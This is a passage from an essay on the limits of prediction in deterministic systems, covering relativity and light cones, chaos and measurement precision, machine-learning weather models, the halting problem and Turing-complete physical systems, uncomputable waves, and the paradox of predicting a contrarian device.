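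Ismael argues that the problem remains even in Newtonian physics, which sets no speed limit. A predictor could then in principle learn of everything that had ever happened. Suppose she knows the positions and velocities of a million bodies and works out that two of them will collide in a second. Newton's laws also allow a world with the same million bodies and one more, which pulls the two apart. The collision follows only if she adds the premise that no other bodies exist. Ismael holds that no collection of particular facts includes that fact, so a predictor could gather data forever and still be unable to know the total state of the universe.

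Even a survey of every region of space, which would count "this region is empty" as a particular fact too, would not give the predictor enough data. Geroch's *Prediction in General Relativity* (1977) describes two rocket ships that bounce a body back and forth between them, faster and faster, and speed apart so quickly that they leave every region of space in a finite time. Newton's laws also allow the reverse, in which bodies rush in from infinitely far away. Before they arrived, these bodies were nowhere in space, so no survey could have found them.

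Ismael makes a stronger claim based on relativity, which has no universal time order for events that no signal could connect. There is therefore no absolute fact that the 6 a.m. flash had already happened by noon. A traveller who passes Earth at noon on Monday, moving away from the spacecraft at 70% of the speed of light, would date the flash about 1.4 hours after passing Earth. On Ismael's view, events outside a predictor's past light cone are no more settled for her than events in her future, and information about the total state is really information from the future. Ismael uses this to explain why nobody could give a predictor the facts needed for a self-defeating prediction.

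That conclusion goes beyond the physics of signals. Someone who thinks that all events, past and future, are equally real can accept every number in the table and still deny that the flash was unsettled. Both sides agree that the predictor cannot know about it at noon.

### Curved universes

Geroch considered an observer who has to collect the data. She sends out assistants who spread over a region, record every part of it and come back. To determine what will happen at the centre of the region a year later, she needs data on everything within one light-year, but the assistants at the edge take more than a year to return. By then the event is over, and her calculation is a retrodiction, an inference about the past. In the flat space-time of special relativity the data always arrive too late, so no observer can predict any event by this standard.

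General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, allows space-time to curve, and prediction is possible in some of the universes it allows. In the universe Einstein proposed in 1917, space is finite but has no edge, like the surface of a ball. Such universes are called closed. If the farthest place were 10 billion light-years away, an observer who waited 10 billion years could have received data about the initial state of every place, and these data would determine everything afterwards. Geroch found that an observer can predict events and then live through them only in a closed universe, and Manchak (2008) also proves this in *Is Prediction Possible in General Relativity?*

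Manchak then tightens the definition by requiring that the observer also be able to know that she can make the prediction. She cannot know this if the theory allows another universe that would look the same to her so far but continue differently. Under this definition, prediction is essentially impossible in general relativity, even in closed universes. Geroch had already shown how easily such universes arise. Cutting a small ball out of the future of an ordinary space-time changes nothing an observer would see beforehand, but radiation could later emerge from the hole. He suggested changing the theory to ban such holes, which would not affect anything anyone has observed.

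McCoy (2015), in a reply also called *Prediction in General Relativity*, objects that these results use an unreasonable idea of prediction. Physicists have tested general relativity by predicting the slow turning of Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight, and it would be strange to say that they predicted nothing. To make these predictions, physicists assume that no unseen body is about to arrive from outside their light cone. McCoy argues that this inference is sound and of the same kind as the inference from past observations to the laws, which everyone in the debate accepts.

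He also points out that the theorems overstate what an observer can know, because they assume she knows everything in her past light cone. Real light scatters, and some of it never reaches her. In an almost empty universe, radiation carrying complete data from a whole region would have enough energy to bend space-time noticeably, which would change the situation the data described. McCoy is right that, in scientific practice, a forecast can be a prediction without being certain. But Laplace's intelligence was supposed to be certain, and McCoy's argument makes certainty harder to reach for a predictor inside the universe.

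### Precision

Even if a system is small enough to store and near enough to observe, the predictor has to measure it, and every measurement has limited precision. Consider a system whose state is a number between 0 and 1, and whose law is to multiply the state by ten at each step and drop the digit before the decimal point. From 0.471392 it goes to 0.71392, then 0.1392, then 0.392. The law is deterministic and easy to apply, but a predictor who has measured only the first three digits, 0.471, knows just one digit of the state two steps later and nothing about the state after that. Each further digit she measures lets her predict one more step.

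Chaotic systems behave in much the same way, as Jacques Hadamard found in 1898 for a point gliding over certain curved surfaces. A small starting error δ₀ grows on average to

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt),

where the rate λ depends on the system. The ball on the rounded hill also magnified errors exponentially, but only while it rolled off the top. A chaotic system does it again and again while staying within bounds. The forecast is useless once the error is as large as the whole range of the system. If δ₀ is measured as a fraction of that range, this happens at

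t = (1/λ) ln(1/δ₀).

If errors grow exponentially at a rate of 1 per day, an initial error of one millionth of the range grows to the full range in ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, days. Measuring ten times more precisely adds ln(10), or about 2.3, days, however precise the measurement already was.

| Starting error, as a fraction of the range | Forecast lasts |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.1 days |
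| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 days |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 41.4 days |

The precision in the last row is roughly that of the best atomic clocks, and few other instruments come near it. A forecast for a year would need about 159 correct digits. Storing 159 digits is easy, so for a single quantity the difficulty is measuring them.

In *Gargantuan Chaotic Gravitational Three-body Systems and their Irreversibility to the Planck Length* (2020), Tjarda Boekholt, Simon Portegies Zwart and Mauri Valtonen tested how precise a simulation of three bodies moving under Newton's law of gravity must be. They released the simulated bodies from rest, ran the motion forwards and then backwards, and checked whether the bodies returned to their starting positions. The more digits the computer kept, the fewer runs failed. For three massive black holes, they concluded that up to 5% of cases would need positions specified more finely than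 the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, and called these cases fundamentally unpredictable. That conclusion assumes that distances below the Planck length have no physical meaning. Newton's equations contain no smallest length, and exact data would still determine the motion.

The atmosphere is chaotic, and meteorologists have long put the limit of day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. P. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025) challenged this limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They used GraphCast, a model that Google DeepMind had trained on decades of past weather, and adjusted the starting state of each forecast until the forecast fitted the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. This method can't be used for real forecasts because it requires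 the later weather, but the result suggests that better starting data could greatly extend them. However, part of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults, since the same starting states reduced the error of another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%.

A more basic objection is that learned models may understate how fast errors grow. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) gave Pangu-Weather tiny disturbances and found that they lacked the very fast early growth seen in models built on the physics of the atmosphere. Pangu-Weather's results would wrongly imply that there is no limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast. Selz and Craig did not test GraphCast, but a model with this fault would make better starting data look more valuable than they are. If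 tiny errors grow much faster than large ones, each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the total may never exceed a few weeks, as with the nested swirls.

### Which obstacles are matters of principle?

For a system in which errors grow at a steady rate, precision is a practical obstacle to predicting any particular date, because some finite number of digits is enough. It becomes an obstacle in principle if the predictor has to cover the whole future, since that takes infinitely many digits and no finite memory can hold them. The same is true for systems that can be predicted only a finite time ahead, however small the initial error. The uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics also limits how precisely anyone can measure a particle's position and momentum together.

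In flat space-time, the speed of light makes it impossible in principle to predict the future with certainty, though well-founded forecasts remain possible. In a closed universe, an observer might in principle wait until she had all the data. The storage limit holds in any universe whose laws allow two states that differ only outside the predictor. Strong determinism could remove this limit, but the predictor might still not know its own place in the history.

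All of these limits are much weaker for a small system inside a well-shielded box. A predictor could store the system's state, and no outside signal would matter as long as the shielding worked. The predictor would still have to finish its calculation before the predicted event happened.

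## Could a machine compute the future, and in time?

Suppose a predictor knows the exact state of a small system in a sealed box and the law the system follows, so it only has to calculate what the system will do. If the predictor works in steps, as people and computers do, the calculation can still fail, either because no procedure gives the answer or because the answer arrives after the event.

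### Turing machines and the halting problem

The standard model of step-by-step calculation is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, a head that stands at one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a finite table gives the symbol to write, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and the next state. The machine stops if it enters a halting state.

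For example, suppose the head starts on the leftmost 1 of a row of 1s, with 0s everywhere else, and the table is "on a 1, leave it and move right; on a 0, write 1 and halt". This machine turns 111 into 1111 in four steps, so it adds one to a number written as a row of 1s. If the second instruction were "on a 0, leave it and move right", the machine would never halt.

Turing also designed a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. Most mathematicians accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can do any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules.

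A Turing machine is a deterministic system. Its complete state consists of the symbols on the tape, the position of the head and the internal state, and its table gives each complete state exactly one successor. The three-cell universe works the same way but has only eight states.

It is sometimes very hard to tell whether a machine will ever halt. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, mentions a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts only if it finds one. Nobody knew in 1990 whether this machine halts. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, showed that it never halts.

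The halting problem asks for one procedure that gives the right answer for every program and every input. The usual proof that there is no such procedure, as Hamkins and Nenu (2024) set it out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, goes like this:

1. Suppose there is such a procedure, and call it H. Given the text of any program and any input, H always finishes and correctly answers "halts" or "never halts".
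2. Use H to write a new program, Q. The input to Q is the text of some program p. Q first runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
3. If H answers "halts", Q goes into an endless loop. If H answers "never halts", Q stops at once.
4. Run Q on the text of Q. If H answers "halts", Q loops forever. If H answers "never halts", Q stops. Either way, H is wrong about Q.
5. H was supposed to be right about every program, so H cannot exist.

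Q does the opposite of each program on one input, just as the lamp's function f differed from each program on the list at one place. No program could have removed the failures from that list, because that would require solving the halting problem, that is, determining which programs run forever without giving an answer.

People usually credit Turing with this proof, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor the argument in his 1936 paper. Turing wanted machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and proved that no procedure can tell which machines will print infinitely many digits. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the main ideas are all in the 1936 paper.

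### Physical systems that compute

The halting problem bears on physics because a physical system can go through the same steps as a Turing machine. In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle bouncing between mirrors can do this.

A simplified version of Moore's code uses ordinary decimals. The symbols to the right of the head become the digits of a number x, and those to the left, reading outwards, become the digits of a number y. If the symbols to the right are 0, 1, 0 and those to the left are 1, 1, 0, then x = 0.010 and y = 0.110. When the head moves one cell to the right, a 0 passes from x to y, so that x = 0.10 and y = 0.0110. Moving the head therefore multiplies one number by ten and divides the other by ten, apart from the digit that changes sides. Writing a symbol changes a leading digit, which shifts that number by a fixed amount.

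Now let x and y be the coordinates of the point where a particle crosses a flat surface. Pairs of curved mirrors can do the stretching and shrinking by spreading out or squeezing together a bundle of possible paths, and other mirrors can do the shifting. Extra digits next to the head record the internal state. Particles that represent different symbols and states cross the surface in different regions, so each region can have its own mirrors, and a finite number of mirrors is enough. The particle then returns to the surface, and each crossing is one step of the computation. The machine halts if and only if the particle ever crosses a certain region, so no procedure can tell, for every exactly known starting point, whether the particle will ever get there.

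Moore stressed that this differs from chaos. The number that loses its first digit at each step is chaotic, but someone who knew all its digits could easily predict it, because its first digit after a million steps is the digit now in place 1,000,001. For the particle between the mirrors, even exact data give no such way to jump ahead.

Miranda and Ramos (2025) proved in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* that a flat billiard table with one ball and fixed walls can be Turing complete, meaning able to run any program. Moore had suspected that systems with so few dimensions were too simple for this. The ball's position along a line gives a number between 0 and 1, which encodes both the Turing machine's tape and the position of its head. Each instruction has its own corridor of the table. Curved walls move the head, and a jagged wall reads the tape with facets that slope one way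 where the symbol is 0 and the other way where it is 1.

A bouncing ball can retrace its path, so two different computations can never merge. Miranda and Ramos therefore used reversible Turing machines, in which each complete state has at most one predecessor. Charles Bennett had proved in 1973 that reversible machines can compute anything ordinary ones can. If the machine halts, the ball hits the final wall at a right angle, retraces its path, and repeats the trip forever. If the machine does not halt, the ball's path never repeats. So no procedure can determine, for every starting point, whether the ball's path is periodic.

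Nobody could build this table. The facets for a head k cells to the right of the start are 3^(−(3k+2)) times as wide as the line is long. If the line were a metre long, the facets would be narrower than a proton by the tenth cell.

Fluids can compute too. In *Universality in computable dynamical systems*, González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2025) review a construction in which a particle drifts through a fluid without viscosity in a curved three-dimensional space. Each time the particle returns to a certain disc, it lands on the point that encodes the next step of the computation. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) does the same for a fluid with viscosity. Both flows are steady, meaning that the velocity at each place never changes, so the state of the fluid, as its equations describe it, is easy to predict. But no procedure can always work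 out whether a particle drifting in the fluid will ever reach a given region.

The simplest known example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. In Rule 110, each cell holds a 0 or a 1 and looks only at its two neighbours:

- a cell that holds 0 takes the value of its right neighbour;
- a cell that holds 1 keeps it, unless both neighbours also hold 1, in which case it becomes 0.

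In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 can run any program if the row is endless and starts with a suitable repeating background. Small patterns travel along the row and carry out the computation by changing when they collide.

### What exactly is undecidable?

If a system has a computable law and its exact state has a finite description, anyone can find its state at step 1,000 by applying the law a thousand times. This works for the three cells, Rule 110 and the particle between mirrors, so only questions with no time limit can be undecidable for such systems.

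| Question | Unlimited number of states | Finite number of states |
|---|---|---|
| What is the state at step 1,000? | Run the law | Run the law |
| Will X happen by step 1,000? | Run the law | Run the law |
| Will X ever happen? | No procedure works in every case | Run the law until a state repeats |

Even for the last question, running the law will eventually confirm every true "yes". A "no" is harder to confirm, because X may still happen after any number of steps without it. But a finite system of N bits must repeat a state within 2^N steps, and after that nothing new can happen, so a "no" can be confirmed by then. For example, the three cells started at 001 repeat a state before reaching 000, so they can never reach it.

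Undecidability also concerns a whole class of cases. Any single case has a yes-or-no answer, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gets it right. Sometimes a proof shows which, as Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. A proof can also settle many cases together. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that any Turing machine with five working states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, either halts within 47,176,870 steps or never halts. For four working states the limit is 107. But no program can compute this limit for every number of states, because such a program would solve the halting problem. One could run a machine up to its limit and, if it was still going, conclude that it would never halt.

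Svozil, in *Physical Unknowables*, draws the much stronger conclusion that, since a physical system can contain a universal computer, "certain future events cannot be predicted and are thus provable indeterministic". This does not follow in the usual sense of "deterministic", because each state of the computer has exactly one successor, whether or not anyone can tell how the computation ends. Svozil also says that determinism does not exclude unpredictability in the long run, and that provable unpredictability even requires determinism, so "indeterministic" here may simply mean "unpredictable". In that case, the halting problem is no evidence that the future is undetermined.

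Svozil also holds that the longest time a deterministic system of n bits can take to recur grows faster than any computable function of n. This is true of programs n bits long with unlimited tape, but a system whose entire state fits into n bits must recur within 2^n steps.

Undecidability may not affect any real system. As Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) explains, it requires something infinite, such as an endless tape or infinitely precise positions, which no laboratory system has. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, calls the results profound but thinks they have no implications for humans. Moore replies that it is "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Oceanographers, for example, treat the sea as continuous because nobody can track its molecules.

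There is also some evidence that undecidability depends on perfect precision. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) covers systems in which small enough disturbances do not change which states lead to which. A computer can always decide whether such a system will ever reach a given state, using memory that grows no faster than a power of the size of the question.

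Whether anyone could build the mirrors does not matter for defining determinism. An ideal computer outside the universe, with exact data and unlimited time, could work out where Moore's particle will be at any crossing, so the particle is predictable in that sense. But if predictability means that the computer can answer every question about the future, the particle shows that a deterministic system can be unpredictable, because some questions about its future are undecidable. This limit applies only to reasoners that cannot complete infinitely many steps. A God who could complete them could check every crossing and see whether the particle ever reached the region. The physicist Toby Cubitt told Quanta Magazine that even with "God's view" of such a system, "you still can't predict what it's going to do", but that is not true of a God with this ability.

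### Uncomputable waves

The guarantee about step 1,000 depends on the state having a finite description. Most physical theories describe states with real numbers, which have infinitely many digits. Mathematicians call a real number computable if some program can approximate it to any precision.

A simple question about a number can be undecidable even when a computer can approximate the number as closely as we like. Myrvold, in *Computability in Quantum Mechanics*, defines a number x for each program. If the program halts after w steps, x is −2^(−w), and if it never halts, x is 0. We can compute x to within 2^(−n) by running the program for n steps and taking x to be 0 if it is still going. But deciding whether x is less than zero means deciding whether the program halts, which no procedure can do for every program. If x were a particle's position, no procedure could always tell whether the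 particle was exactly at zero or slightly to the left of it, even if the particle never moved.

That kind of failure matters little in practice, because a predictor could still give the position to within a millionth of a millimetre. Richards and Pour-El (1981), in *The wave equation with computable initial data*, found a case in which approximation fails too. They proved that under the wave equation, which describes how sound and light travel, a three-dimensional wave can have a computable height everywhere at time 0 but a height at time 1 that no program can compute.

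It is easiest to see how this can happen in a wave that looks the same from every direction. Suppose that the wave is momentarily still at time 0 and that its height at distance r from a central point is f(r). If waves travel at speed 1, the height at the centre at time t is

f(t) + t·f′(t),

where f′ is the slope of f. The slope matters because the wave arrives at the centre from all sides at once.

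Now build the starting wave out of ripples, one for each program that halts. Number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. If program k halts after w steps, then near r = 1 its ripple has the height

4^(−k) · 2^(−w) · sin(2^w (r − 1)).

A program that never halts gets no ripple, and one that runs for a long time before halting gets an extremely low one, so a computer can find f to within 2^(−n) by running the first n programs for n steps and ignoring the rest. But the ripples of slow programs are also extremely narrow, so they are still steep. At r = 1 the slope of ripple k is exactly 4^(−k), however long the program took. The height at the centre at time 1 is therefore the sum of 4^(−k) over all the programs that halt. The kth base-4 digit of this number is 1 if program k halts and 0 if it does not. Computing the number would solve the halting problem, so no program can do it.

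This seems to show that a deterministic law can take computable data to an uncomputable result in a finite time. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in a 2002 paper on whether "wave computers" can "beat the Turing machine". They proved that a program can compute the later wave if the predictor has the slopes of the starting wave as well as its heights. In the ripple example, the slope at r = 1 was already uncomputable at time 0. According to nLab's *computable physics*, Weihrauch and Zhong also argued that a different notion of computability is the right one for physics, and that waves stay computable under it.

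Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, considered how someone might use such a wave to compute what a Turing machine cannot. Preparing the starting wave exactly would require fixing infinitely many of its properties, but an experimenter can guarantee only finitely many. The experimenter could prepare a series of waves whose heights approach the right ones, but their results at time 1 might not settle on any value, because the slopes could still be badly wrong. If the slopes also approached the right ones, the results would settle on the right value, but no program can compute those slopes.

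Myrvold thinks a prediction is usable only if small changes in the data change it only slightly, since nobody can set up an experiment perfectly. Pour-El and Richards proved that, under mild conditions, a linear equation turns all computable data into computable results exactly when it is continuous in this sense. Whether the wave equation is continuous depends on how one measures the difference between two waves. Low, steep ripples barely change a wave's height but change its energy a lot. If one measures the difference by energy, computable waves stay computable.

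The wave is therefore a much weaker counterexample than it first appears. It shows that perfect data must include everything the law depends on, to any precision required. Boche and Pohl (2022) point out in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* that computing slopes is a general problem for digital computers. Some smooth curves have computable heights but uncomputable slopes.

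### Shortcuts

Even if a program can compute the answer, it is only a prediction if it comes before the event. The three cells allow a shortcut, because their history repeats. Some systems that never repeat also have shortcuts. In the cellular automaton Rule 90, each cell becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they are the same. Starting from a single 1, the row develops like this:

| Step | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
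|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without the rule that 1 and 1 give 0, each cell would add its two neighbours, and the numbers would be the binomial coefficients of Pascal's triangle. In Rule 90 a cell shows 1 if its number in the triangle is odd. At step 4 the numbers in positions −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Only the first and last are odd, so only positions −4 and 4 show 1. The odd-numbered positions hold 0 because the triangle has no entries there.

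In general, if t + j is even, the cell at position j after t steps shows 1 exactly when the binomial coefficient "t choose k" is odd, where k = (t + j)/2. By a nineteenth-century theorem, the coefficient is odd exactly when, with k and t each written as a sum of distinct powers of two, every power in the sum for k is also in the sum for t. For position 24 after 1,000 steps, k is 512. Since 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, which includes 512, the cell shows 1. Computing every cell the pattern could have reached by then would take about a million updates.

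The shortcut works for any starting row, because Rule 90's result for a row with many 1s is a combination of its results for rows with a single 1. After 1,000 steps, each cell depends on just 64 of the starting cells.

Rule 110 probably has no shortcut like this. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting it is among the hardest problems that computers can solve in a reasonable number of steps. If many processors working together could predict Rule 110 very quickly, they could also solve every other problem in that class very quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that. Some rows are still easy to predict. For example, a row of all 0s never changes.

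Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, notes that one can always calculate what a physical system will do by simulating each step, and calls a system computationally irreducible if there is no substantially quicker way. An irreducible system can still be decidable. For example, Rule 110 on a ring of 100 cells must eventually repeat itself, so its behavior is decidable, but a predictor may have no better way to find its state at step 1,000 than to simulate all thousand steps.

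### How fast can a predictor be?

No program can predict all other programs much faster than they run. Suppose a program F could determine whether any program halts within T steps, and for large T needed only T/1,000 steps to do so. One could then write a program that takes its own text as input, uses F to check whether it will halt within a billion steps, and does the opposite. F returns a result within a million steps. If the result is "no", the program halts soon afterwards, well within the billion. If the result is "yes", the program loops forever. F is wrong in both cases. A predictor facing a contrarian device may fail for a different reason.

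Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the general version, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. It states that with enough extra time computers can always solve more problems. For example, a computer can solve some yes-or-no problems in n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, but not in n² steps. The theorem guarantees that some problems have no fast solution, but it does not show that any particular physical system is irreducible.

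Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, use a similar argument to answer the physicist Roger Penrose. Penrose had argued that if the history of the universe followed a computable scheme, a person could in principle calculate what they were about to do and then do something else, so the scheme was probably not computable. Calude and colleagues reply that the calculation would come too late. They argue that no universal computer can predict every computer, where predicting a computer means having, for each of its programs, a program that gives the same output in less time. A universal computer that could do this would have to predict itself. But of all its programs that print a certain output, at least one takes the least time, so no other can print that output sooner.

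The proof is sound, but it rules out only a predictor that is faster than everything, including itself at its fastest. Calude and colleagues go too far when they conclude at one point that algorithmic prediction is impossible. A computer can still predict an eclipse, because the planets' motion is not the fastest way to compute their positions. The proof also compares numbers of steps, but whether a prediction arrives in time depends on how long those steps take. A computer that takes a billion steps a second can easily keep ahead of a system that takes one step a second.

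The laws of physics limit that advantage. Calude and colleagues cite Daniele Mundici's result that a computation of n steps taking time t and using energy E must satisfy t ≥ n²ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. They infer that computations of more than 10³⁰ steps are infeasible. By Mundici's formula, a computer that used as much energy as the world does in a year, roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules, would need at least two days for 10³⁰ steps. Real computers fall far short of this performance, but most predictions need far fewer steps.

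In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated how much the universe could have computed since the Big Bang. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly any system can change from one state to a clearly different one. A system with energy E can do this at most 2E/(πħ) times a second, or about 6 × 10³³ times for each joule. Lloyd applied this limit to all the energy in the region from which light has had time to reach us, and concluded that the universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations, on about 10⁹⁰ bits if gravity is left out.

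A question about a finite system can therefore be decidable and still take too long to answer. A system of 400 bits has more than 10¹²⁰ possible states. If its law took it through most of them before repeating, and there were no shortcut for predicting them, even a computer made of the whole universe could not have worked out by now whether certain states would ever occur.

Lloyd's limit also means that part of the universe cannot simulate the rest step by step if the rest is computing as fast as physics allows, unless the part has at least as much energy as the rest. Ordinary matter computes far more slowly than this in any way that matters for a forecast. A one-kilogram laptop contains enough energy for about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second but performs perhaps 10¹². It can still predict where Jupiter will be next year, because Jupiter's orbit depends on a few numbers and hardly at all on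 what the planet's atoms are doing.

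## What happens when the predictor must tell a machine that does the opposite?

Suppose an inside predictor now has exact data about the whole universe, the true laws, and a computer that finishes any calculation at once. It can still fail if it has to report its prediction to a contrarian device, a machine that receives a prediction of its next act and does the opposite. The box with the red and green lights was one example. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, gives another, a computer program a few lines long. It asks the user to predict whether it will choose "true" or "false", then chooses the other one. Anyone can read the code, and nothing in it is random.

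### The paradox of predictability

Rummens and Cuypers put the puzzle into a simple form. At time t₀ someone asks the predictor whether a device will do 0 or 1 at time t₂. At t₁, between those times, the predictor must print its prediction P on a slip of paper. The device scans the slip, and at t₂ it performs its act A. The device follows the rule

A = not-P,

and the predictor succeeds only if

P = A.

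Suppose a device reads the predictor's output, 0 or 1, and does the opposite. If the predictor prints 0, the device does 1, and if it prints 1, the device does 0. A correct prediction P would have to satisfy P = not-P, which neither 0 nor 1 does.

This is paradoxical because in a deterministic universe the laws and the state at t₀ fix what the device will do at t₂. A predictor that knows both should be able to deduce what the device will do, yet any prediction it prints will be wrong.

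The outcome depends on what the predictor does when no answer would be correct. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that it prints 0 by default. The slip then shows 0 at t₁, and the device does 1 at t₂. Both events follow from the state at t₀ and the laws, and an outside predictor would foresee both.

The inside predictor can also work out what the device will do. From its own program, it can compute that it will print 0 and that the device will then do 1. But it can't correctly announce this by printing 1, because the device would then do 0. Similarly, a person sitting in silence can know that she is silent but can't truthfully say so aloud.

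A device that reads slips of paper limits what the predictor can correctly announce, but not what it can know. If a device instead scanned the predictor's memory and did the opposite of any prediction it found there, the predictor could not even store a correct prediction of what the device would do.

### The debate of the 1960s and 1970s

In 1950 Popper argued that no machine could fully predict itself. Ten years later Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, considered a person who hears a prediction of their own choice. He assumed that the brain works as mechanically as a clock. Suppose a scientist with complete data about your brain predicts that you will choose tea and seals the prediction in an envelope. You choose tea, so the scientist was right. MacKay asked whether you would have had to accept the prediction if you had read it beforehand.

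MacKay thought not. The scientist's calculation was about a brain that did not contain the belief "I am going to choose tea". Believing it would have changed your brain, so the calculation would no longer have applied. The scientist might be able to find another forecast that allowed for its own effect and would come true if you believed it. But it would depend on your believing it, so you would not be mistaken to doubt it. MacKay concluded that a choice is logically indeterminate for the person choosing until they make it, even if the brain is a deterministic machine.

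The physicist Peter Landsberg and his co-author D. A. Evans objected that MacKay counted a forecast as true only if it would stay true whoever heard or believed it. The forecast in the envelope was true, even though it would have been false if you had read it and changed your mind. Similarly, "It will rain tomorrow, and you don't believe that it will" may well be true, although you could never correctly believe it. MacKay was right that you may be unable to accept a correct forecast of your own choice without making it incorrect, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about what you will choose.

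Michael Scriven argued in his 1965 paper on "an essential unpredictability in human behavior" that a prediction can fail even if it is sealed in an envelope. His contrarian has the same data and ability to calculate as the predictor, so it copies the predictor's calculation, finds out what the prediction is, and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that the data must imply either a false prediction or none at all.

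That conclusion confuses what the data imply with what the predictor can deduce from them. If the predictor defaults to 0 and the contrarian works this out and does 1, the original data imply both the predictor's 0 and the contrarian's 1. An outside predictor could deduce both, and only the predictor whose answer the contrarian works out can't give the right one.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a different gap in 1966. Scriven had assumed that the predictor and the contrarian could both finish their calculations. But the predictor has to work out what the contrarian will calculate, and the contrarian has to work out what the predictor will calculate. In a simple version, suppose that each can copy the other only by going through all of the other's steps and then taking at least one more. If the predictor takes p steps and the contrarian takes a steps, then

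p ≥ a + 1 and a ≥ p + 1.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2, so no numbers satisfy both. If the predictor has more time, it can correctly predict a contrarian that ran out of time, but if the contrarian has more time, it escapes prediction. Scriven's argument requires both to finish.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, also thought in 1971 that the outcome depended on speed of computation. The predictor might announce 0 but secretly expect the device to respond with 1. If the device discovers the secret prediction, it switches to 0, and the predictor revises its secret prediction. This continues until t₂, and whichever calculates faster wins.

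Requiring the predictor to announce its prediction at a fixed time ends this race. Takács describes a predictor that must press a red or a blue button at 11:59 to show which bulb will be lit at noon, while a sensor makes sure that the other bulb lights up. The sensor has a full minute for this simple task, so the predictor's speed doesn't matter. The predictor could be right if it waited until a billionth of a second before noon, too late for the circuit to respond, but that would hardly be a prediction. Ismael points out that the causal order is what matters here. The device acts after the announcement and because of it, so the predictor can't pre-empt it.

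Landsberg and Evans also saw that the paradox isn't specific to people, since anyone can program a computer to output 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1. Syrakos considers their 1970 paper the clearest analysis of the paradox so far. The debate died down soon afterwards, and Rummens and Cuypers revived it in 2010.

### Predictions as causes

Rummens and Cuypers hold that a predictor inside the universe fails because its prediction is a physical event that helps cause what comes next. They compare two sets of equations. In their notation, if U₀ is the state of the universe at t₀, the laws fix the printed prediction as g(U₀) and the device's act as h(U₀).

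| | Outside predictor | Inside predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the laws | P = g(U₀), A = h(U₀) | P = g(U₀), A = h(U₀) |
| What success requires | P* = A | P = A |
| Quantities to find | P, A and P* | P and A |

The outside predictor's prediction, P*, is not an event in the universe. It can take whatever value it needs to, so the three equations always have a solution. The inside predictor's prediction, P, is an event in the universe, and the laws have already fixed both P and A. The inside predictor succeeds only if P matches A, and neither can be adjusted to make that happen. They may match, but determinism doesn't guarantee it, and a contrarian device ensures that they don't.

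This account also explains why most predictions are safe. An astronomer who calculates where Jupiter will be next year moves ink or electrons whose gravity pulls on Jupiter far too weakly to matter, so for practical purposes A doesn't depend on P. When a prediction is about people, A often does depend on P. Rummens and Cuypers think that people can accept or reject a prediction of what they will do, and may well reject it if, for example, they learn that someone made it to manipulate them. They call this "take-it-or-leave-it control" and consider it compatible with determinism.

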